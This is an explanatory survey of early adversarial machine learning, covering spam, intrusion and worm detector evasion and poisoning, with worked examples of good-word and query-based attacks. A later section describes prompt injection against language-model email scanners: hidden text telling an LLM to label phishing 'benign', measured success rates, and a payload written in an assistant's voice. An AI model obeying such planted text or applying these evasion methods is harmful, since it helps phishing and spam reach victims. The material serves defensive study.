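# Early research on fooling spam filters, intrusion detectors and image classifiers, and how defenders responded (2002–2008)

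## How the classifiers of the mid-2000s worked and how they could be attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, an intrusion detector sorts network traffic or program behaviour into normal and hostile, and an image classifier sorts pictures by what they show. By the early 2000s, developers often let an algorithm derive the rules from labelled examples instead of writing them all by hand. Spammers and intruders altered their messages and programs until the classifier gave the wrong answer. Researchers first studied these alterations systematically between about 2002 and 2008, in a field now called adversarial machine learning.

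Most of the early work concerned spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) describe the contest between spammers and filter developers up to then. Filters that learned from word counts did well at first. Spammers then began to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Developers modified the filters to catch those tricks, and spammers moved on to new ones. The same pattern appeared in fraud detection and in web search, where site owners manipulated pages and links to raise their ranking. Simple arithmetic explains why a few innocent words could be enough to get an advertisement for pills delivered.

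### Features, weights and a threshold

A filter of this period worked from features, which are measured properties of a message, mostly whether a given word occurs in it. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Every token in the subject line or body counted as a feature, as did many properties of the headers. Just under 290,000 features remained after Lowd and Meek dropped those that occurred fewer than ten times.

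Each feature has a weight, positive if it points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the features present in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Such a classifier is linear. If each feature is an axis in space, the messages whose scores equal the threshold lie on a flat surface that separates the messages the filter blocks from those it lets through.

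The naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, gets its weights by counting. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a message with features x₁ to xₙ is spam as P(spam) × P(x₁…xₙ | spam) / P(x₁…xₙ). The same formula holds for legitimate mail, and dividing one by the other removes the denominator. What remains is hard to estimate, because hardly any two messages contain exactly the same combination of words. The "naive" step is to treat the features as independent of one another within each class, so that the probability of the combination becomes a product of single probabilities:

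P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = P(spam)/P(legit) × P(x₁ | spam)/P(x₁ | legit) × … × P(xₙ | spam)/P(xₙ | legit)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log P(spam)/P(legit) + log P(x₁ | spam)/P(x₁ | legit) + … + log P(xₙ | spam)/P(xₙ | legit)

Every term after the first depends on only one feature. If the feature records whether a word occurs, its term has two possible values, one for "present" and one for "absent". Subtracting the "absent" value from both and adding it to the constant at the front leaves a term that equals a fixed weight when the word is present and zero when it is absent. The naive Bayes filter is therefore linear. A word that occurs in 1.1% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about 2.4, which is the natural logarithm of 11 plus a correction of about 0.01 for the "absent" case.

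The maximum entropy filter, which statisticians call logistic regression, has the same form as naive Bayes but is trained differently. Naive Bayes models what spam and legitimate mail each look like and calculates its weights from that model, while maximum entropy fits the weights directly so that the sum separates the two classes as well as possible on the training data. If two words always occur in the same messages, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, whereas a directly fitted filter can divide the weight between them. On the Hotmail data, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both blocked the same share of legitimate mail.

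A filter can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a malicious input that it lets through, such as spam that reaches the inbox. A false positive is a legitimate input that it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so a comparison of two filters means little unless one of these rates is the same for both. Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10%. They concede that this sounds excessive and attribute part of it to users who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is.

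The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Dalvi and colleagues derive it from four utilities, one for each combination of the filter's decision and the message's true class. The filter should block a message when the odds that it is spam exceed the loss from blocking a legitimate message divided by the loss from delivering spam. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, delivering spam −1 and blocking a legitimate message −10. Relative to a correct decision, blocking a legitimate message then loses 11 and delivering spam loses 2, so the filter should block a message only when it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

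### A worked example

A simple example filter has a threshold of 0 and weights for five words: pills +2.4, free +1.6, draft −1.8, meeting −1.5 and regards −1.0. If these are naive Bayes weights, "pills" is about eleven times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "draft" is about six times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Any other token has a weight of 0.

| Words in the message | Score | Result |
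|---|---|---|
| pills, free | 2.4 + 1.6 = 4.0 | blocked |
| pills, free, draft, meeting | 4.0 − 3.3 = 0.7 | blocked |
| pills, free, draft, meeting, regards | 4.0 − 4.3 = −0.3 | delivered |
| p1lls, free | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 | blocked |
| p1lls, free, draft | 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2 | delivered |

The spammer can get past the filter in two ways. One is to add three good words, meaning words the filter counts as evidence of legitimate mail. This makes the message longer but leaves the sales pitch intact. The other is to misspell "pills", which removes the largest weight, and then add one good word. This makes the advertisement look shabbier. Both work because the score is a plain sum, so evidence of legitimate mail cancels evidence of spam. The sum also doesn't account for how out of place "draft" is in an advertisement for pills.

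The defender cannot solve this by moving the threshold. Lowering it to −0.5 would stop both disguised messages, but it would also stop a colleague's note asking whether someone is free to look over a draft. That note scores 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, the same as the second disguised message, so the filter cannot distinguish the two.

How many words a spammer needs depends on how negative the most negative weights are. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights of their two filters so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. The strongest good word then had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, where a single word could move the median blocked spam almost two thirds of the way to the threshold. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, but its strongest good words were more useful to an attacker who knew the weights. The two filters also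 differed in how well they resisted attackers who had to find the weights from outside.

### The assumption that an adversary breaks

In ordinary learning theory, the algorithm picks, from the classifiers it can represent, the one with the smallest total error on the training examples. This works if the same probability distribution generates both the training examples and the future inputs, an assumption that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, call stationarity. Errors on a large sample then approximate errors in use, so a filter that works on last month's mail should also work on next month's.

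In the worked example, the weight of −1.8 for "draft" is right as long as spammers write the way they did when the developer collected the training data. Once they paste "draft" into every advertisement, the word is common in spam and the weight no longer fits current mail. The filter's good score on old test messages was accurate, but it doesn't show how well the filter catches the new spam.

Data also change without an adversary, as when new products come on the market or people write about new things. Learning methods that cope with this concept drift existed by 2004. Dalvi and colleagues argue that these methods do not solve the problem of adversaries, because they let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier. A spammer's changes do depend on the classifier, for example when the spammer adds "draft" to messages because the filter gives that word a large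 negative weight.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) formally models attacks as a game in which training data and later inputs each have a distribution. In one version, the training distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the later one, possibly with knowledge of the trained classifier. In the other, the attacker also influences the training distribution. This second version is realistic for spam, since a filter retrained on incoming mail learns partly from messages that spammers wrote. Practitioners also tend to assume that examples are independent of one another, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) lists among the assumptions that attackers frequently try to break.

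### Sorting the attacks

Most later work builds on a 2006 article by Barreno and colleagues that classifies attacks along three axes.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters training through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone. The second axis is specificity, which ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input of a broad kind. The third axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets hostile inputs through as false negatives. An availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless and its administrator may switch it off.

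Later writers mostly call causative attacks "poisoning" and exploratory attacks "evasion", and Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, treat the terms in each pair as equivalent. Poisoning closely matches causative attacks, but exploratory attacks include more than evasion. They also include sending a classifier queries, or test inputs, just to learn how it labels them. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it, which is an exploratory attack on integrity.

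In 2010 Barreno and colleagues illustrated the combinations with a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training (poisoning) | Before a campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages that contain the campaign's words in another order, so that the filter learns to accept them | The attacker sends spam padded with the vocabulary of normal mail, and the retrained filter starts to block normal mail |
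| Attacker does not influence training | The spammer replaces telltale words with less common synonyms or changes the headers | The attacker sends spam under the victim's address, and bounces and angry replies swamp the victim's inbox |

Each of the four kinds of attack can be targeted or indiscriminate, which makes eight classes. The pills message belongs in the lower left cell, and it is targeted if the spammer needs to get that particular advertisement through. Barreno and colleagues found few published attacks on the learning parts of a system that belong in the lower right cell. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot influence the training has easier ways to do it.

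Huang and colleagues later added privacy to the scheme as a third violation, in which an attacker uses a classifier's responses to infer confidential information. The current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the March 2025 edition of AI 100-2, keeps all three. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), as the document is titled, separates predictive systems, such as spam filters, from generative ones, such as chatbots. It divides attacks on predictive systems by stage. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and privacy attacks happen after deployment, as do some availability attacks, such as queries chosen to use up computing power. It also divides attacks by whether the attacker aims to violate availability, integrity or privacy.

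The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's capability and knowledge, which were not separate axes in 2006. Capability covers what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model, or only the inputs. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse as an objective and has separate classes for attacks through prompts.

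The term "targeted attack" has changed meaning. Barreno and colleagues use it for an attack aimed at a particular input. Vassilev and colleagues, when discussing evasion, use it for an attack in which the attacker chooses which wrong class the input receives. Biggio and Roli keep the older sense and call the newer one "error specificity". The newer distinction doesn't matter for a spam filter, because it can misclassify a given message in only one way.

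### Chronology, 2002–2008

The entries on intrusion detection and worm signatures follow the survey in the 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues.

- **2002:** Wagner and Soto construct intrusions that imitate a normal program's sequence of system calls (its requests to the operating system) and so escape the detector pH.
- **2002:** Tan and colleagues independently rework attacks on two Unix programs to escape a similar detector, stide.
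- **January 2004:** Graham-Cumming describes training a second spam filter on the responses of the first, in order to find words that get spam through.
- **March 2004:** Stern, Mason and Shepherd test what happens to a filter that learns from spam containing common English words.
- **2004:** Wittel and Wu implement a simple attack that adds common words to spam.
- **August 2004:** Dalvi and colleagues model classification as a game between a filter and an adversary who both have costs.
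- **2005:** Lowd and Meek measure how many good words a spammer needs, with and without test messages to the filter.
- **August 2005:** Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, give algorithms for reverse engineering a linear classifier.
- **March 2006:** Barreno and colleagues publish their taxonomy and calculate the effort needed to shift a simple anomaly detector through its training data.
- **2006:** Newsome and colleagues mislead Polygraph, which learns to recognise worms, by planting irrelevant features in its training samples.
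- **2006:** Chung and Mok get the worm detector Autograph to block legitimate traffic.
- **2006:** Fogla and Lee formalise attacks that encrypt hostile traffic so that its statistics match those of normal traffic.
- **2006:** Globerson and Roweis train a classifier to withstand the deletion of its most informative features.
- **2006:** Sculley and colleagues use inexact matching to recognise disguised spellings in spam.
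- **2007:** The machine learning conference NIPS hosts a workshop on adversarial environments in computer security.
- **2008:** Nelson and colleagues poison the spam filter SpamBayes so that it blocks legitimate mail.

### When the field began

Many readers first learned of the subject through adversarial examples for deep networks, which are images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a network name the wrong object. Biggio and Roli object to papers that date the field from the publication of that finding, which they place in 2014. To their knowledge, Dalvi and colleagues did the first work in 2004 and Lowd and Meek followed immediately. They call the altered spam messages in those papers the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also cite the 2007 workshop as a sign that the field was established, and a still earlier demonstration by Matsumoto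 and colleagues that fingerprints made of plastic-like material could fool biometric scanners. They argue that research on deep networks had also rediscovered well-known phenomena and spread misconceptions about how to evaluate a defence.

Biggio has a stake in this question, since Vassilev and colleagues credit his group with finding an effective way to generate such examples in 2013, independently of the deep learning researchers. But the record supports him and Roli on the dates, and the NIST history also gives 2004 for spam filters. It is less clear how much the two bodies of work have in common. A spammer adds whole words that readers can see and needs only to keep the message persuasive, while the images that made the subject famous look unchanged.

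If anything, 2004 is too late a date for the first evasion attack. The detectors that Wagner and Soto and Tan and colleagues defeated in 2002 had learned what normal behaviour looks like from recorded examples, and Barreno and colleagues group both attacks with the later ones on spam filters. The dates given for the first poisoning attacks may also be too late. Vassilev and colleagues give 2006 for worm signatures and 2008 for spam, but conference slides from the open-source filter project SpamAssassin (2004) describe a poisoning experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd and date its report to 25 March 2004. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed the data and concluded that the poisoned filter had become more likely to mistake legitimate mail for spam.

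The NIST history begins with theoretical work by Kearns and Li from 1988. It lists this work under evasion, which seems to be a mistake, because both articles by Barreno and colleagues say the proof concerns how many maliciously chosen errors in its training data a learning algorithm can tolerate.

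## Changing the words of a message without access to the filter

In 2004 a spammer usually did not know the weights in other people's filters and could not see whether a particular message had reached the inbox, but did control the text. A word-based filter decodes the message, splits it into tokens, looks up what it has learned about each token and combines the results into a score.

Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) sorts spammers' tricks by the step of filtering they interfere with. Tokenization attacks break up a suspicious word, for instance with spaces or HTML layout code, so that the filter splits the text in the wrong places. Obfuscation attacks disguise a word by swapping letters, or hide the text with an encoding such as Base64. Statistical attacks leave the suspicious words in place and add others to outweigh them. Wittel and Wu call a statistical attack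 weak if the added words are purely random, and strong if the spammer makes an educated guess about which words the filter associates with legitimate mail.

### Splitting and disguising words

Breaking up or misspelling a word keeps the filter from counting that word's weight, as with "p1lls" in the worked example. The benefit seldom lasts, because hardly anyone writes "p1lls" in legitimate mail, and after a few labelled examples the filter gives the misspelling a positive weight of its own. Wittel and Wu consider it a major advantage for filter developers that most traces of evasion occur only in spam. Filters can also undo some disguises before they count anything, for example by decoding Base64.

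Adding or replacing words leaves fewer such traces. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) reports a comparison in which splitting and disguising words had little effect on accuracy, while adding and substituting words reduced it significantly.

### Adding random words and common words

Wittel and Wu tested statistical attacks on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They drew 3,000 spam messages from the public collection SpamArchive and 3,000 legitimate ones from the SpamAssassin project. Both filters blocked the short message they tried to disguise, which had a subject line about hidden spies and Trojan horses, one sentence offering to erase spyware, and a link.

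They then added between 10 and 400 random words and made 1,000 versions at each length. One series used words from a dictionary, the other a list of common English words from which they had removed the spammy ones. CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", gave these results:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
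|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Adding 100 common words was thus slightly more effective than adding 400 dictionary words. SpamBayes calculates one score for evidence of spam and another for evidence of legitimate mail. The added words lowered the spam score and raised the legitimate score, and Wittel and Wu remark that the filter was working as designed. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, and the filter still accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words.

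With CRM114, adding more common words raised the median spam score. Wittel and Wu suggest that the random strings contained sequences of words that CRM114 had come to associate with spam. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two filters also differed in their training. Wittel and Wu trained SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages but CRM114 only on those it had misclassified, as its documentation recommended. Every version of the test message also came from the same short advertisement. Wittel and Wu call for a test that varies the features and the learning algorithm separately.

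### Guessing which words are good

Lowd and Meek could measure a word list more directly because, unlike their simulated attacker, they had trained the filters and could look up every weight. On the scale they used for the Hotmail filters, adding words whose weights total −1 gets the median blocked spam message through. The number of words an attacker would need is therefore 1 divided by the list's average weight, with the sign reversed. These estimates are cautious in one respect, because they use a false positive rate of 10%, and filters were easier to fool in a brief trial at 5%.

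The attacker has three ways of choosing words. The simplest is to pick them at random from a dictionary. The second is to take the most frequent words in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek found these using Reuters news articles from 1987, the written and spoken parts of the British National Corpus, and 1992 posts from the discussion network USENET. The third is to rank words by how much more frequent they are in ordinary English than in spam, for which Lowd and Meek used a month of messages from a public spam archive.

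Adding random dictionary words raised a message's spam score on average in both filters. The words' average weight was about 0.008 in naive Bayes and 0.002 in maximum entropy. With naive Bayes, adding 132 of them would have doubled the median blocked spam's distance above the threshold. By 2004 most email was spam, and many spammers were already pasting in random words, so an uncommon word that the filter had seen at all had probably occurred in spam. Wittel and Wu had got the opposite result with SpamBayes and suspected that the training mail or the scoring method explained the difference.

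The other two methods work, but they need very different numbers of words:

| Source of ordinary English | Frequent words: naive Bayes | Frequent words: maximum entropy | Frequent in English, rare in spam: naive Bayes | Frequent in English, rare in spam: maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
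| USENET | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Common words do little because a word such as "people" turns up about as often in spam as in legitimate mail, so its weight is close to 0. Seven of the eight figures for frequent words are larger than the number of words in the list used, which was 1,000, or 865 for USENET, so an attacker would have to find hundreds more words that were just as good.

Comparing ordinary English with spam gets around this, because naive Bayes calculates its weights in much the same way. The attacker can't get other people's legitimate mail, so he uses public text instead. Articles from 1987 and posts from 1992 were good enough.

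Lowd and Meek summarise the result as 150 words or fewer for either filter, which makes the attack look somewhat easier than it was. The figure of 112 words for naive Bayes came from the Reuters list, but an attack using that list needed 735 words against maximum entropy. The figure of 149 words for maximum entropy came from the USENET list. A spammer who didn't know which filter the recipient used would not have known which list to choose. The safest choice would have been the spoken English list, which required at most 256 words against either filter. Attackers who can send test messages to the filter need far fewer words.

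Later research still uses a stand-in for the filter. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a "magic word" attack, in which the attacker trains a support vector machine and uses it to find words that make spam look legitimate. The same words also worked against decision trees, logistic regression and a neural network.

### One word repeated a thousand times

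An attacker can fool a filter that counts repeated words by repeating a single, almost neutral word enough times. SpamBayes and another filter, DSPAM, recorded only whether a word occurred in a message. POPFile counted every repetition because its developers considered a word that appears several times more important than one that appears once.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, added the word "one" 1,000 times to a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile had correctly identified as spam. In the recipient's POPFile database, "one" was only slightly more indicative of legitimate mail (53.6%) than of spam (46.4%), so each copy multiplied the odds of spam by 0.464/0.536, or about 0.87. The advertisement started at odds of about 5,800 to 1, so 61 copies would have been enough to make the odds even. After 1,000 copies, POPFile put the probability of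 spam at about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. This figure is unrealistically low because naive Bayes treats every copy of "one" as independent evidence.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimate that a randomly chosen common word would work 50% to 80% of the time, while POPFile users normally reported that less than 1% of spam got through. They based the estimate on the share of common words that leaned towards legitimate mail in several long-time users' databases, not on a test with many messages. They also found that correcting the mistake could do damage, because when the user marked the message as spam, POPFile added 1,000 to the spam count of an ordinary word and became more likely to block legitimate mail containing it.

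The weakness came from a design decision and was easy to fix. Guillion and Graham-Cumming propose limiting how many times a word counts within one message, ignoring words whose probability is close to 0.5, or extending the list of common words that POPFile already skipped.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Added words make a message longer, and a block of unrelated words is a sign of spam. By 2005 the filter developer Zdziarski had published an algorithm for detecting such blocks. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues tried replacing the suspicious words instead of adding new ones.

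Their program looked up each word's spam probability in a copy of SpamAssassin that they had trained on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages. If the probability exceeded a limit, such as 60%, the program searched the lexical database WordNet for words with a similar or more general meaning. Other language tools determined whether the word was a noun or a verb and which of its senses fitted the sentence. The program then chose either the candidate with the lowest spam probability or a random one. The random choice was meant to prevent the same replacement from appearing in every message and becoming suspicious.

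This only works if the recipient's filter gives words weights similar to those in the attacker's copy. To check, Karlberger and colleagues compared the 100 most frequent words in spam from different months of 2006 and found that, on average, about 80% of them were the same. The vocabulary of spam was therefore stable enough for an attacker to rely on. But a word's weight also depends on legitimate mail, which varies more from one user to another, and they did not compare legitimate mail.

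They applied the method to 100 spam messages from May 2007. With a limit of 60% and the lowest-probability synonyms, the number that each filter missed changed as follows:

| Filter | Original wording | Synonyms | Synonyms and swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 53 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 | 23 |

DSPAM, which depended mostly on word statistics, missed more than twice as many messages after the substitution. SpamAssassin blocked a message at 5 points, and its word statistics could contribute at most 3.5. The substitution cut the share of messages with that maximum from 30% to 2%. SpamAssassin still blocked many messages because they linked to an address on a block list, which could add more than 10 points by itself. Karlberger and colleagues had removed every header except the subject line, which favored the attacker because the headers might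 have given the filters more evidence.

The new wording also made some advertisements worse. The program replaced "link" with "nexus" and "go" with "locomote", and it put the phrase "weight passing results" in a testimonial for a diet product. It found no synonym for 23% of the words it tried to replace. Brand names such as Viagra are especially hard to replace because customers have to recognise them. Karlberger and colleagues suggest letting a person choose the readable versions, which is feasible for a spammer who sends one text to millions of people.

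### Hidden text in current email

HTML email lets spammers add text that the recipient never sees, so the addition doesn't lengthen the visible message or spoil the pitch. Wittel and Wu listed layout tricks and fake HTML tags among the methods in use in 2004. Security companies now call this text salting.

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million phishing messages that the email security company had detected since April. The visible part offers gift cards or reward points that are about to expire. The hidden part contains stories and project notes full of words such as "puppy", "training" and "book", which are meant to outweigh "rewards", "expires" and "card". This is the good word attack of 2004 with the good words hidden. The senders crop the hidden block to nothing, set its height to zero and shift its text about 10,000 pixels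 to the left of the screen, so that it stays hidden if one of these instructions fails. The count includes only messages that Barracuda detected, so it doesn't show how often the trick works.

This text has become much easier to produce. Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that a filter could not rely on spotting lists of unrelated words, since a spammer could find web paragraphs rich in good words or use a language model to write sentences containing them. According to Barracuda, attackers now use generative AI to put a different story in every message.

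Senders also split words with hidden characters. The 2024 study *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* found 186 messages in which invisible characters broke up a suspicious word, but only 23 with whole hidden words inserted into risky sentences. A sender may need to know a good deal about the filter's countermeasures to insert words effectively.

A campaign in 2026 used the same trick on a much larger scale. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes messages offering business loans in which an invisible character split words such as "funding". The character came from a little-used part of the Unicode standard that most fonts do not display. Microsoft had written a search rule for these characters because researchers had shown that the characters could carry hidden instructions to AI systems. The rule matched about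 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and dropped sharply after 15 May. In the messages Microsoft examined, the characters only split words and contained no instructions.

The recipient reads "funding", but a filter that looks for that exact string doesn't find it. A machine learning model may be affected too, since many models split text into pieces of words and would receive "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding". Deleting invisible characters before any analysis defeats the trick. These characters are also strong evidence of abuse, because they hardly ever occur in ordinary mail, apart from the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. By Microsoft's own assessment, other layers of its protection, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on these characters.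 Other filters may do worse.

Hidden text is harder to treat as proof of spam because legitimate newsletters use the same layout instructions to hide tracking images or to keep separate versions for phones and large screens. *Too salty to handle*, which draws on monitoring by Cisco's Talos threat researchers from March 2024 to July 2025, found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail but acknowledges these ordinary uses. It recommends removing invisible text before passing the message to the classifier. Microsoft can also take a picture of the message and analyse the words in it.

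### Text addressed to a language model

Some filters now use large language models to judge what a message is trying to achieve. Cisco Talos gave the HTML source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, which described the email's intent as "neutral". Adding a short piece of hidden text changed the answer to "positive". The demonstration used only one email, but it shows that harmless text can influence such a model, as it did the word-counting filters.

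A sender can also give the model instructions, which is called prompt injection. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice of 6 September 2025, found by the security company StrongestLayer. The invoice contained hidden text with instructions for an "LLM" to classify the message as "benign". *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested such instructions and reports success rates of 1.3% against Claude-4, 4.2% against GPT-4o and 12.3% against Grok-3. Even the lowest rate would matter to someone who sends a million messages. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that injected text generally worked better in parts of the HTML that people do not see than in visible parts.

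Open instructions are still rare in real attacks. They make up less than 1% of the prompt injection that the email security company Sublime Security sees, according to Bertiger and Wescott in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*. Nearly all the rest is hidden harmless text, which they also count as prompt injection. One scam about cloud storage contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in a font of size zero, and a fake health insurance message contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's product caught both. "We did not see it work," Wescott said of the tactic in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, although he could imagine cases in which it would.

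*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), which Sublime published in June 2026, describes a more direct attempt. A phishing email contained a link to a supposed shared document. Below a long blank space came text that imitated data from a web browser, followed by sentences in the voice of an AI assistant, including a statement that it ignores embedded instructions. The sender had set this text in small grey type, but it was visible to anyone who scrolled down far enough, so a filter that only removes invisible text would have left it in place. Sublime's system flagged the injected text and found other evidence as well. The link led from a Google address to a malicious site, the sender had never written to the company before, and the email included an unrelated conversation.

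## Finding a filter's weak points by sending it test messages

At a conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile project showed that a spammer who can find out what a filter did with each message can discover which words help spam get past it. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian spam filtering, had argued in December 2002 that spammers had no means of finding these words. To outweigh the incriminating words in an advertisement, they would have to add words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms from their work, and these differ from one recipient to the next.

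### A second filter trained on the first

Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message and tried to get it past POPFile. By his later account in Virus Bulletin, the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. He then added a web bug, a remote image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens the message. When a mail program fetched the image, he knew that copy had got through, and he trained a second Bayesian filter on its random words. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

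He considered the attack impractical. Wittel and Wu agreed that it took too much effort against one user but thought it might be useful against a large group sharing one filter. Lowd and Meek also pointed out that the attacker learns very little unless some random group of words happens to get a message through. If the delivery rate stayed at 0.04%, 10,000 messages would produce only about four successes to learn from.

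On a mailing list for Python programmers, Skip Montanaro objected that Graham-Cumming could have avoided the 10,000 messages by taking words from his own web pages and public posts. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this too, and that it worked less well than probing but was practical. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email address online were "pure ham" (filter developers call legitimate mail "ham"). A spammer's program that collects addresses from web pages could collect such words at the same time.

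The obvious defence against web bugs is to stop the mail program from fetching anything. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, a talk for system administrators, Graham-Cumming (2004) advised buyers to ask vendors whether their software did this. Blocking images was not enough, because spammers also used frames and a background-sound tag that loaded a silent file. Fetching also had to be blocked for messages in quarantine. Virus Bulletin also lists non-delivery reports and mail server error messages as leaks, and concludes that closing these leaks defeats the attack "trivially".

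A mail system could also mislead the spammer by fetching the images in every message, blocked or not. Wittel and Wu note that a web bug shows only that something accessed the message, not that a person read it or that the filter left it unmarked. If every message triggered its web bug, the spammer could not use the bugs to tell which messages had passed the filter.

Both defences assume that the attacker depends on the recipient's mail program for feedback. That is largely true of a personal filter such as POPFile, but not of a webmail service, where a spammer can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox. Wittel and Wu observe that filters tailored to each user give better results, while a single filter for the whole organisation is easier to deploy. But an attacker with an account can test a shared filter from inside, unlike a filter tailored to another user.

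### Two messages that differ in one word

In Lowd and Meek's attacks, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, then turns one into the other by adding or removing a word at a time, sending each version to the filter as a query. Because the first and last versions get different labels, the label must change at some step, and the versions just before and after that step differ in a single word. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness, because the attacker can tell from it whether the word's weight is positive or negative.

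The reason is a short subtraction. Let w·x be the score of a message x and T the filter's threshold. If the filter blocks s⁺ and delivers s⁻, then

w·s⁺ > T ≥ w·s⁻, and so w·s⁺ − w·s⁻ > 0.

Everything the two messages share cancels, leaving only the weight of the one word f that differs, multiplied by +1 if f occurs in the blocked message and by −1 if it occurs in the delivered one. So f must have a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second.

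In the worked example at the start, the filter blocked "pills, free, draft, meeting" but delivered the same message with "regards" added. From these two verdicts alone, an attacker learns that "regards" is a good word. The attacker also learns that the blocked message is close to the threshold, since adding any word at least as strong as "regards" would get it through. The attacker can therefore test other words by adding them to the blocked message.

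### First-N and Best-N

In the First-N attack, the attacker adds one dictionary word to the barely blocked message, sends it, and removes the word before trying the next. The attacker lists every word that gets the message through and stops after finding N of them.

How well this works depends on where the search for a sign witness stops. Suppose it ends with the message "free", which scores 1.6 in the worked example. Adding "draft" (−1.8) gets it delivered, but adding "meeting" (−1.5) does not, so the attacker misses a good word. If the search ends with "pills", at 2.4, none of the three good words is strong enough, so the attacker finds none of them. Lowd and Meek say this is rare in practice with a large vocabulary, and the attacker can start again from another pair of messages.

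Best-N looks for the strongest good words. It first collects good words as First-N does, and collects spammy words by adding candidates to the barely delivered message and seeing which ones get it blocked. The attacker then adds each spammy word to the barely blocked message together with each good word in turn. If the filter delivers the result, the good word outweighs the spammy one. Each spammy word thus divides the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group has more than N words, the attacker can discard the weaker one. If it has fewer, all of its words go on the final list and the search continues among the rest. After ten spammy words in a row make no difference, the attacker fills the list with random words from those still under consideration.

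Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each of their Hotmail filters, with 23,000 dictionary words as candidates. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, next to their best results without feedback:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
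| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

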